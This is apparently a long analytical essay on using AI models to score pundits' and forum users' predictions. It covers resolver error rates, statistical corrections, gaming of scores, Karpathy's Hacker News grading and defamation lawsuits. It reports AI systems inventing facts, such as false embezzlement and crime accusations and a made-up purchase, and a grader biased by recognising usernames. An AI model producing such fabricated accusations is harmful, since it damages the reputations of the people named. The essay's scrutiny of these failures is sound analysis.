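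| Resolver's error rate | Calder's score | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 5% | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| 17% | 63% | 50% | 13 points |

The rival's score doesn't change because, at a 50% hit rate, wrong predictions marked right balance right predictions marked wrong. Errors would raise the score of a columnist who was right only 30% of the time, to 37% at the higher error rate. If the resolver's error rate, e, is the same for two speakers, the gap between their hit rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so their order can't reverse unless the resolver is wrong more than half the time.

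### Correcting for unequal errors

Real resolvers tend to err in one direction. In several of the earlier tests, models treated missing evidence as a "no". Since most predictions say that something will happen, a resolver that does this marks right predictions wrong more often than it marks wrong predictions right.

Such a resolver's sensitivity is the share of right predictions it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong predictions it marks wrong. If the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 96%, a speaker who is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.04, or 49.6%.

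Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for it:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this speaker, that gives (0.496 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.456/0.76, which is the true 60%.

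*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true score. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones gives too high a score to anything that is right less than 75% of the time, and too low a score to anything that is right more often.

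The bias also varies with the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and estimated the model's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. At those rates, the formula corrects an observed rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed rate of 20% unchanged.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which people have to measure by checking verdicts. One of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples needs about 200 checked cases to get a margin of error below five points either way. For the resolver above, checking 100 right predictions and 100 wrong ones would leave a margin of about 6.5 points on the corrected 60%. Those checks would take about 43 hours at the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's expert needed. Correcting a score with too few checks can be worse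 than leaving it uncorrected. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three labelled examples to estimate one judge's specificity on a set of films, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### False accusations

A person's score can be nearly right even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. If a resolver with a 5% error rate judges 1,000 predictions, of which 600 are right, it will mark 30 of the right ones and 380 of the 400 wrong ones as wrong. So 30 of its 410 "wrong" verdicts, or 7%, are mistaken. At a 17% error rate, 102 of its 434 "wrong" verdicts are mistaken, or 23.5%.

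The most accurate speakers suffer most from this, because they make few real mistakes for the false ones to hide among:

| Speaker is truly right | False share of "wrong" verdicts, 5% error rate | False share of "wrong" verdicts, 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 2% | 8% |
| 60% of the time | 7% | 23.5% |
| 90% of the time | 32% | 65% |

With the less accurate resolver, nearly two-thirds of the mistakes attributed to the best forecaster would be resolver errors. Even with a 5% error rate, someone with 60 correct predictions has a 95% chance of having at least one marked wrong, and each such error may have legal consequences.

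A tracker could have a person check every "wrong" verdict before publishing it. For the 1,000 predictions, that means 410 checks, or about 89 hours, at the lower error rate. If the checker is always right, the checks fix every correct prediction that was marked wrong. But the 20 wrong predictions that the resolver marked right still count as right, so the score becomes 62% instead of 60%. At the higher error rate it becomes 67%. Everyone's score is then a little too high, and the scores of people who are often wrong rise the most. The ranking still improves, because at an error rate of 17% the 20-point gap between Calder and her rival shrinks to 16.6 points, compared with 13 without the checks.

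### Fifty predictions or a hundred

Even a perfect resolver would give noisy scores, because some predictions come right by luck. Collecting everything a person ever predicted doesn't solve this if readers use the record to decide how far to trust the next prediction. For someone who is truly right 70% of the time, 95% of records would fall within these margins:

| Predictions per person | Margin on one score of 70% | Margin on the gap between 70% and 50% |
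|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±9 points | ±13 points |

If the resolver is equally likely to mark a right prediction wrong and a wrong one right, its errors lower a 70% score by two points at a 5% error rate and by seven points at 17%. Sampling error is larger than either drop in every row. It stays larger until each person has about 2,100 predictions at the 5% error rate, or about 190 at 17%. Beyond that, more predictions mainly make the score look more precise without removing the bias.

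Resolver errors also increase the number of predictions a tracker needs to compare two people. With a perfect resolver, it needs about 90 predictions each from Calder and her rival to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. It needs about 113 from each if 5% of the verdicts are wrong and about 217 if 17% are.

Few records are that long. Krugman had the best score in the Hamilton study, with 15 of 17 predictions right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 64% to 99%. Kathleen Parker, also in the top category, got four of six right, which is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 96%.

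Skill is easier to measure in forecasting tournaments, where everyone states probabilities on the same questions, but even tournaments need many questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, simulated a forecaster who always knew the true probabilities and compared them with others whose forecasts contained random noise. The least accurate of these beat the perfect forecaster in about 8% of tournaments with 50 questions, and one with half as much noise won about 24%. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who want to identify skilled forecasters to ask at least 100 questions.

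These figures assume that the predictions are independent, and pundits' predictions often aren't. The Hamilton students credited much of Senator Chuck Schumer's score, 11 right out of 13, to his being a Democrat in a year when Democrats won. A commenter on *Scoring the pundits* (Daniel, 2011), a blog post about the study, guessed that conservatives would have looked more accurate around the 2010 election. If 100 predictions come in groups of five on the same subject, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 33 independent predictions.

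### Errors that reverse a ranking

Suppose a resolver marks 20% of Calder's right predictions as wrong, perhaps because she writes about local matters that get little coverage online, but only 5% of her rival's. It also marks 5% of each person's wrong predictions as right. If Calder is truly right 60% of the time and her rival 55%, Calder scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%, and her rival scores 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 54.5%. Scoring more predictions with the same error rates would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

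Errors can rank a less accurate forecaster above a more accurate one even when the resolver is unbiased. Kota's best vote was wrong on 7% of the questions about sport and 42% of those about companies. If those errors fell equally in both directions, an analyst who was right about companies 70% of the time would score 53%, while a sports pundit who was right 60% of the time would score 59%. A resolver that favoured its maker's chief executive could reverse a ranking with much smaller errors if the executives being compared had similar accuracy.

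*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the same biology questions from a standard exam, and another model, Mistral Large, judged their answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to barely more than the 100% that guessing would give. It did somewhat better on Qwen's.

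| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction, same error rates for both | −33.0 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points (margin from −64 to +53) |
| Hand-checked sample for each, adjusted by the judge's verdicts | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the result worse because it divides the gap by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. That divisor was about 0.38 here, so the correction made a gap that was already in the wrong direction about 2.6 times as large. This judge was unusually poor, and a tracker's resolver should do much better, but correcting everyone with a single pair of error rates is still risky.

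The last method in the table, prediction-powered inference, starts from a hand-checked sample of each person's predictions. Suppose a tracker has 300 of Calder's predictions and a person checks 50, finding 64% of them right. If the model marked 56% right among those 50 and 59% among all 300, the simplest version adds the three-point difference to the checked score and gives 67%. Versions used in practice make a smaller adjustment when the model's verdicts don't closely track the human ones. Even this method exaggerated Gemma's lead threefold, though it got the order right. A tracker would need about 11 hours of checking for each person it scores.

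### Missing, invented and miscounted predictions

If an extractor misses predictions at random, a person's score becomes less precise but not biased. Finding only 71 of Calder's 100 predictions would widen the margin of error on her score from 9 points to about 11.

Missed predictions bias a person's score when they were right more or less often than the predictions that were found. Suppose Calder made 60 plain predictions, half of them right, and 40 vague ones, three-quarters of them right, so that she was right 60% of the time overall. An extractor that finds 90% of the plain predictions and 50% of the vague ones would give her 42 out of 74, or 57%, which is only about three points too low despite the large difference in recall. A collector who looks for blunders would distort her score much more. If the collector found all 40 of her wrong predictions and half of the 60 right ones, she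 would get 30 out of 70, or 43%.

When an extractor invents predictions, a person can be marked wrong for things they never predicted. Suppose an extractor returns 50 items from Calder's podcast, but only 30 are real predictions, and 21 of those came true. The other 20 are jokes and hypotheticals, six of which happened to come true. Her score falls from 70% to 54%. The resolver made no mistakes, but 14 of the 23 items marked wrong are things she never predicted. If the extra 20 items had been trivial announcements, her score would have risen instead.

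Bookkeeping mistakes can also distort a record. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI-generated forecasts about politics and the economy, published a scorecard in July 2026 with an average Brier score of 0.202, somewhat better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. In October its founder withdrew the figures. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) reports that an audit found the system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a later probability instead of the one first published. Using a later probability can change a score a lot. A forecast of 40% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.16, but only 0.01 if the system uses a later forecast of 10%.

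World Monitor had also annulled 92 of its 124 resolved entries, mostly because their terms were too vague. The site deserves credit for publishing both that number and the audit. But a score based on the other 32 entries is little evidence of how the annulled ones would have scored, particularly since 76 of those were about infrastructure.

### Why hit rates mislead

A person's score can be misleading even when every prediction has been found and judged correctly, because some predictions are much easier than others. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the example of predicting every day that the sun will rise tomorrow. He was writing about the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had published 25 predictions for 2021 with a probability for each, from 25% that the Lakers would win the basketball championship to 95% that Joe Biden would end the year as president. Alexander praised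 the exercise but doubted that the score would mean much, since another pundit's questions might be slightly easier or harder.

Stating probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Someone who correctly gives an event a 95% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If the event has a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.24, although the forecast is just as good. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly.

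If the probabilities on Yglesias's list were all exactly right, he could expect an average score of about 0.17. He could have improved that to 0.11, without any more skill, by skipping the 13 of his 25 predictions that were between about 21% and 79%.

Daniel objects that counting hits, the usual method when speakers give no probabilities, ignores confidence. Someone who wins three £100 bets and one £10 bet, and loses six £10 bets, is right only 40% of the time but ends up £250 ahead. The Hamilton students recorded how certain each prediction sounded on a five-point scale, but their published score used only the direction of each prediction. A hit rate therefore gives people who sound certain the same credit as people who hedge in proportion to the evidence.

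A scorekeeper who has probabilities still needs a suitable formula. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a score equal to the probability given to what actually happened. When forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns a higher average of 0.80. Under the Brier score, or the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, forecasters do best on average by stating their real beliefs.

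Hit rates also need a point of comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half. For the 2025 predictions alone, the two methods give 20% and 45%, because five of the ten were partial hits. The authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.

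They also argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, since most of the predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. This is a fair point, but the hit rate alone isn't enough to judge the record, because we would also need to know how likely the events were. If their average chance was 20%, a forecaster with no special insight would have got about 14 of the 69 right, so 33 would be excellent, but if it was 50%, the same forecaster would have got about 34 right.

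The breakdown by subject is even harder to interpret. The page concludes that the authors understand technology better than they understand dealmakers and governments, because they scored 75% on industry but 38% on both geopolitics and investment. That may be true, but the geopolitics and investment scores come from four predictions each, so changing one verdict from miss to hit would raise either score to 63%. The authors also scored 67% on policy, which is about governments too.

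### Adjusting for difficulty

Alexander suggests comparing pundits with a prediction market by treating each claim as a bet at the market's price. If a contract that pays £1 when the claim comes true costs 60p, the speaker gains 40p if right and loses 60p if wrong. The average profit per claim is the hit rate minus the average price, so the speaker doesn't have to give a probability.

| Speaker | Hit rate | Average price | Profit per contract | Profit if 17% of verdicts are wrong |
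|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only safe things | 95% | 95p | 0p | −15p |
| Makes bold predictions | 30% | 15p | +15p | +22p |
| Backs favourites too often | 50% | 60p | −10p | −10p |

The safe speaker gains nothing from easy predictions, and the bold one gets credit that a 30% hit rate hides. But as the last column shows, equal errors can reverse this ranking, though they can't reverse a ranking by hit rate. They put the safe speaker below the speaker who really was worse than the market, because every false "wrong" on a 95p contract loses nearly a pound. The better the adjustment for difficulty, the more accurate the resolver has to be on predictions that almost everyone expected to come true.

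The price must also come from the day of the prediction. When Metaculus put some of Yglesias's questions to its users, they had about two extra months of news and could see his answers, so Alexander thought the comparison unfair. Their biggest disagreement was over whether Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations in 2021, to which Yglesias gave 70% and Metaculus 38%. The countries did not, so Yglesias gets a Brier score of 0.49 and Metaculus 0.14, but part of that gap may be due to the later date. One way to set a fair baseline is to use the crowd's view just before each forecast, which *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) calculates as the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people.

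ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest between AI and human forecasters, faced the same problem on a larger scale. *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ordinary Brier scores aren't comparable when forecasters answer different questions. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For questions that come from markets, the estimate is the squared error of the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the results. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market's was 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means they did better than the market.

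Beating the market is hard. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. A pundit who matched the market would therefore be doing well, so a tracker should present a score near zero as a good result.

In the institute's simulations, rankings by difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier scores. Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, so someone who mostly answers those has an advantage even after this adjustment. ForecastBench's rescaled index can also change when a forecaster's predictions don't. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the newer questions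 in the pool had a different average difficulty, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

Most remarks on podcasts have no market price, and the other methods need several people to answer overlapping sets of questions. Two columnists may never predict the same thing. One of these methods, Metaculus' Peer score, is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a technique from exam scoring to estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together.

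For those remarks, a tracker could ask forecasters, or a model whose training data ends before the remark, to estimate how likely the event looked at the time. The estimates would be rough. If they were ten points too low on average, every speaker's profit would be ten points too high. That matters little when comparing people on the same subject, but a lot when the estimates are good for one person's subject and poor for another's.

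## What could go wrong if these scores were used to hold people to account?

Once people know their predictions are being scored, they can improve their scores without becoming better forecasters. Suppose Ruth Calder has made 20 bold predictions in her column, and ten came true.

| What Calder does | Her record | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Adds 30 safe predictions, all of which come true | 40 of 50 | 80% |
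| Deletes five columns that contain wrong predictions | 10 of 15 | 67% |

Comparing each prediction with a market price makes it pointless to pad a record with safe ones. If the market gave her 20 bold predictions an average chance of 35%, she has gained 15p per claim. Adding 30 safe predictions at 99p would earn her 1p each and lower her average to (20 × 15 + 30 × 1)/50, or 6.6p. But an average gives her a reason to stop predicting after a lucky run, because an ordinary prediction would lower it. A tracker could therefore also show her total profit, which the padding raises only from 300p to 330p.

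Forethought suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones, and showing novelty beside trustworthiness on the leaderboard. Deletions are easy to track if the tracker saves a dated copy of everything it collects. Calder's record would stay at 10 of 20, with a note that she had removed five columns. Interest is harder to score because someone has to judge it, and pundits could learn which claims a model scores as interesting and make more of them. The gap between a claim and what the market or other commentators expected at the time would be easier to check.

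People may also respond by avoiding checkable predictions. The Redwood Research writer who judged Amodei's forecast about code to be wrong worried that the criticism would discourage specific predictions. The worry is reasonable. Amodei gave a number and a deadline, and his own company's chatbot gave him an F, while Altman's prediction of AGI is harder to mark wrong because he didn't define the term. Tetlock's experts cooperated only because he had promised them anonymity.

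The Redwood writer plans to make a point of praising AI chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions, and would like more forecasts with clear terms about the next three to twelve months. Praise from one blog is a weak incentive, but a tracker could add to it by showing how many checkable predictions each person makes in a year and whether they admitted their misses. Public figures who made no checkable predictions would then be listed with an empty record instead of being left out.

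### Grading ten-year-old forum comments

Scoring can extend beyond people who speak in public for a living, such as columnists and chief executives. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a model grade the users of Hacker News, a technology forum where most people post in their spare time, many under pseudonyms.

In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had ChatGPT 5.1 read the 30 front-page threads for each day of December 2015. He asked it what had happened since, which comments were the most prescient and the most wrong, and what grade each person deserved. The 930 calls took about an hour and cost about $58. Karpathy then published a list of users ranked by their grades.

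He finds the exercise interesting because he believes people can train themselves to predict better, and because people behave as if nobody will ever look up what they wrote, which cheap models make easy to do. He advises people to be good because "future LLMs are watching". He spent a few hours browsing the results and found them very interesting, but doesn't report checking the grades.

The ranked list, Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025), gives a reason for every grade, and some reasons have nothing to do with prediction. One user got an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War. Another got a C for submitting a link, with the note "no visible prediction". For the user in second place, the model's notes describe at least four of 41 comments as barely predictions or hard to test.

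Readers on Hacker News found worse cases:

- Someone wrote that they would love to see Apple's programming language Swift on more platforms, and that it could become a serious competitor to JavaScript. The model treated the hope as a forecast and gave it a C−.
- Someone questioned whether every website needs encryption, then added a note thanking people for raising points they hadn't considered. They got an F.
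- Someone explained why they disliked the website Product Hunt. They got a B−, partly for underestimating how long its approach would last, which they hadn't mentioned.

The error rate is unknown because nobody in the discussion graded a random sample. Critics tend to post the worst examples, while one reader defended the project by citing a comment that had correctly predicted that the headset maker Oculus would be a bigger long-term success than the watchmaker Pebble. Karpathy agreed that the model graded too many comments for being good or bad in a general sense. He also noticed that it recognised many of the usernames, and thought its grades were slightly biased by who the commenters were.

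The arithmetic also confused a reader, who saw that someone with three Fs and a D had an average of D+ (1.46) and assumed it was a mistake. Karpathy calls the method an "imdb-style score", and the published figures fit a formula that adds three imaginary grades of about a B (3.07) to everyone's record. This person's score is therefore (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 × 3.07)/7, or 1.46. The adjustment sensibly stops one lucky comment from topping the list, but three good grades were still enough for sixth place. The page describes the ranking only as an average.

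One reader proposed hiding the usernames, but another replied that a model can recognise well-known users by their writing style. A better suggestion was to extract the concrete predictions first, then judge each as true, false or indeterminate. A grader given only "Oculus will be more successful than Pebble" and a date would not see the author's username or writing style.

Some readers objected to the idea itself, however accurate the grades were. They thought it was dystopian to tell people to behave because a model might one day read their posts. One pointed out that being good doesn't protect people, since it often means disagreeing with the powerful. Others were enthusiastic, and one wanted a browser extension that showed a score next to every username.

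Karpathy is probably right that somebody will do this anyway, which is a good reason to be careful about what one posts. But that doesn't justify ranking people who were chatting about programming languages ten years ago, and the site's summaries of what happened to each topic would have been just as interesting without the ranking. The project was possible because Hacker News keeps whole conversations at stable addresses, where anyone can read them without logging in. If rankings like this became common, people might move to private groups, leaving prediction trackers with less to read.

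Tracking deletions would do further harm to private people, because a hobbyist who removes an old post may be avoiding harassment. That differs from a columnist removing a failed forecast, which hides part of a professional record.

### Defamation and data protection

An "unreliable" rating could drive away a financial analyst's clients, and a verdict that someone broke a promise can imply bad faith. Such judgments are more likely to end up in court than a verdict that Calder was wrong about a tram. A model may also invent facts to support its verdict, as Gemini did when it made up a $9.5 billion purchase.

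Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for such invented claims, and they differ over how much warnings to users matter. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. According to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three separate reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show recoverable damages. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that the journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

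A tracker couldn't count on the same defence, because its readers would be looking up people they know little about and would have no particular reason to doubt the answer. A public ranking is also more like a newspaper than a private chat, and the think tank AEI (2025) points out that someone in Walters' position would have a better chance of winning against a newspaper that printed the false claim.

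The Regional Court of Munich took a stricter view of AI in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the summary as Google's own content because it makes new statements instead of listing links, and held that people's ability to cross-check it doesn't excuse Google. Google still argues that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court's injunction against Google is temporary, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the question in an appeal from another case.

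Forethought thinks a tracker could reduce its legal risk by making its method transparent and stating clearly that it only reports what the method produces. That would probably help in Georgia, but under the Munich court's reasoning, the output would still be the tracker's own statement.

Ignoring complaints adds to the risk. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so a complaint that nobody acted on could become important evidence. The American activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products, including accusations of sexual assault that Google doesn't defend as true. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements date from after the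 second letter. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, though at this stage a claim only has to be conceivable (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statements about itself, including one that Google had engineered a bias against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge wouldn't yet rule out that the system can understand its own programming. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but anyone running a tracker should expect people to quote its model's explanations in court.

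James Keene, a former FBI operative, similarly alleges that Google's AI Overviews continued to publish false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had told Google they were wrong (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). Keene has not proved this, though a judge has let part of the case proceed. A system that writes a new answer for every search can repeat a mistake that someone has already reported. A tracker can avoid this by storing one verdict for each prediction, so that a mistake needs correcting only once.

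Courts have ruled on the substance of few of these disputes. Of the five covered in a Taiwanese survey, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a court had decided only Walters' case by mid-November. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI but never did. A federal court sent a Minnesota solar company's case against Google back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it.

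The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can give people a claim even when nobody has defamed them. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. These rules could cover a mistaken grade next to a username if the person behind the username can be identified. They are harder to apply when a verdict depends on interpretation. If Calder disputes the tracker's reading of "running", it is unclear whether the entry is inaccurate or she merely disagrees with it, so the tracker should show both readings. EU countries make exceptions for journalism, which may give a newspaper's tracker more freedom than a recruitment company's.

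### Evidence from interested parties

The more a score matters, the more reason people have to influence the evidence behind it. A resolver that searches the web will read whatever interested parties have published there, and it may treat many pages that repeat one claim as independent sources.

Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if an event happened as if it didn't. If the odds start even, three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. Three copies of one report raise them only to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the original source would have claimed success either way, the report provides almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 50%.

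This can happen without anyone planning it. The articles that repeated Amodei's verdict on his own forecast all relied on him as their source. A resolver should therefore trace reports to their original sources and count those sources, not the reports. It should prefer records that nobody with a stake in the verdict controls, and save copies of its evidence so that others can inspect them later. When all the evidence comes from one interested party, a human should judge the case.

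Some people can also change the outcomes they predict. One Hacker News reader expected "match fixing" on prediction markets, where a trader might bring about an event to win a bet. A prediction by someone with that much control over the event is a promise, and the tracker should score it as one.

### One model, many scoreboards

Suppose ten newspapers each run their own tracker, and each tracker wrongly marks 5% of correct predictions as wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly mark the same correct prediction of Calder's would be about three in a million. If all ten used the same model in the same way, the chance that all ten would do so would be 5%. With different models, the risk would fall somewhere in between because their errors overlap, as Kota found. Readers who saw the same verdict in ten newspapers would probably think it well confirmed,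 and any political slant in the model would spread in the same way. Each newspaper should at least name the model it uses, so that readers can tell when matching verdicts come from the same one.

Whoever runs a tool decides whose record gets examined. Objection, a startup founded by Aron D'Souza and backed by the investor Peter Thiel, leaves that choice to its customers. *This startup wants AI to police the media* (Straight Arrow News) reports that anyone can challenge a claim in the media before an AI tribunal for at least $2,000. The Intercept (2026) found fees of $2,500 to $5,000 on different parts of the company's website. The company also runs an "Honor Index" meant to show how credible each journalist is.

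beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* excerpts an article by one of the journalists about the experience. The film financier Michael Sackler had paid Objection to assess a five-year-old sceptical article about him. An employee told the journalist by email that the outcome would affect his Honor Index score.

The best argument for Objection is that it promises a ruling in as few as three days, while a defamation suit can take years and cost far more. But even if every ruling were correct, a journalist's score would depend on how often their work upset someone who could spend $2,000 on a challenge. Salon (2026) adds that the system favors documents and on-the-record statements, so a reporter who relies on confidential sources could score badly for accurate work. A prediction tracker has similar trouble with events that leave few public traces.

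The operator of a prediction tracker could mislead people by scoring only opponents, even if every published verdict were accurate. The operator can limit this problem by publishing a selection rule before grading anyone, for example "every guest on these five programmes in 2027", and then scoring everyone who fits it.

### Safeguards for three kinds of use

People need more protection when a mistake can do them more harm. An investor who keeps private notes on which analysts to trust can correct a wrong verdict. But a columnist at the bottom of a public ranking may lose work, and a job applicant may never learn that a score counted against them.

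| Safeguard | Private research aid | Public ranking | Hiring or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes and sources beside each verdict | Enough, if the user reads them | Needed, but many readers won't open them | Needed, and the person scored must see them |
| Abstention when the evidence is thin | Useful | Needed, with a count of unscored predictions | Needed, and a gap must not count against anyone |
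| Right of reply | Unnecessary | Needed before publication | Needed before the decision |
| Human review of "wrong" verdicts | Only for those the user will repeat | Needed for every named person | Needed for every verdict that affects the decision |
| Regular audits | An occasional spot check | Needed, with published error rates | Needed, by an outsider |

For private research, quotes and links are enough because the user can check the few verdicts that matter. One Hacker News reader wanted to run Karpathy's code on their own comments to learn about their biases, which is one of the least harmful uses. The tool Forethought suggests for helping bosses see whose predictions are worth listening to needs the protections in the last column, because it could affect people's promotions even if the scores stay inside the organisation.

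Abstention protects people when the model detects that evidence is missing, but not when it confidently misreads a statement, as it did with the comment about Swift. Catching those errors takes a human reviewer or a reply from the speaker. For example, one email to David Sacks would probably have revealed that his forecast about iPhone upgrades depended on a condition that was never met.

A right of reply shouldn't let speakers rewrite their predictions afterwards, though. Before publishing, the tracker could send the speaker the quotation, the tracker's interpretation of it and the evidence, then print any reply next to the verdict. It would change the verdict only if the reply showed a mistake in any of these. Amodei could then point out that his forecast was true on many teams at Anthropic, and readers could decide whether that was what he had predicted.

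Human review takes far longer than grading by a model. Karpathy's list seems to have run to about 1,500 people. Checking one grade for each would take about 326 hours at the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's expert needed, while the model graded everything in about an hour. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the model's, or the review may become a formality. A tracker that can't do this review could publish the quotations and what happened next, and leave out the grades and the ranking.

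Audits measure a tracker's error rate but don't correct its mistakes about individuals. They are enough for studying groups, such as whether a programme's guests do better than chance, because researchers can correct the average without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Auditors should work without seeing the speakers' names. A Hacker News reader recalled that Slashdot, an older technology forum, had users review moderators' decisions without knowing who had made them, which made the system harder to game.

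Even with all five safeguards, a score wouldn't be a good basis for a hiring decision. Few applicants have made 50 public predictions, and even that many would leave a margin of error of 13 points either way. Those who have would be at a disadvantage against people who never posted anything. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. An employer who cares about forecasting can ask every applicant the same questions with the same deadline, which is fairer and doesn't involve anyone's old posts.

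Regulators have a stronger case for using track records when the subject is a company. A regulator deciding how far to trust an AI company's forecasts about its next model can reasonably check how the company's earlier forecasts turned out. It should read the individual entries instead of relying on a percentage, and it may be able to demand internal information that public trackers can't get, such as how the company counts the code its AI writes. If companies stay silent, a regulator with the legal power could also require them to answer set questions about their own progress, with the terms fixed in advance.
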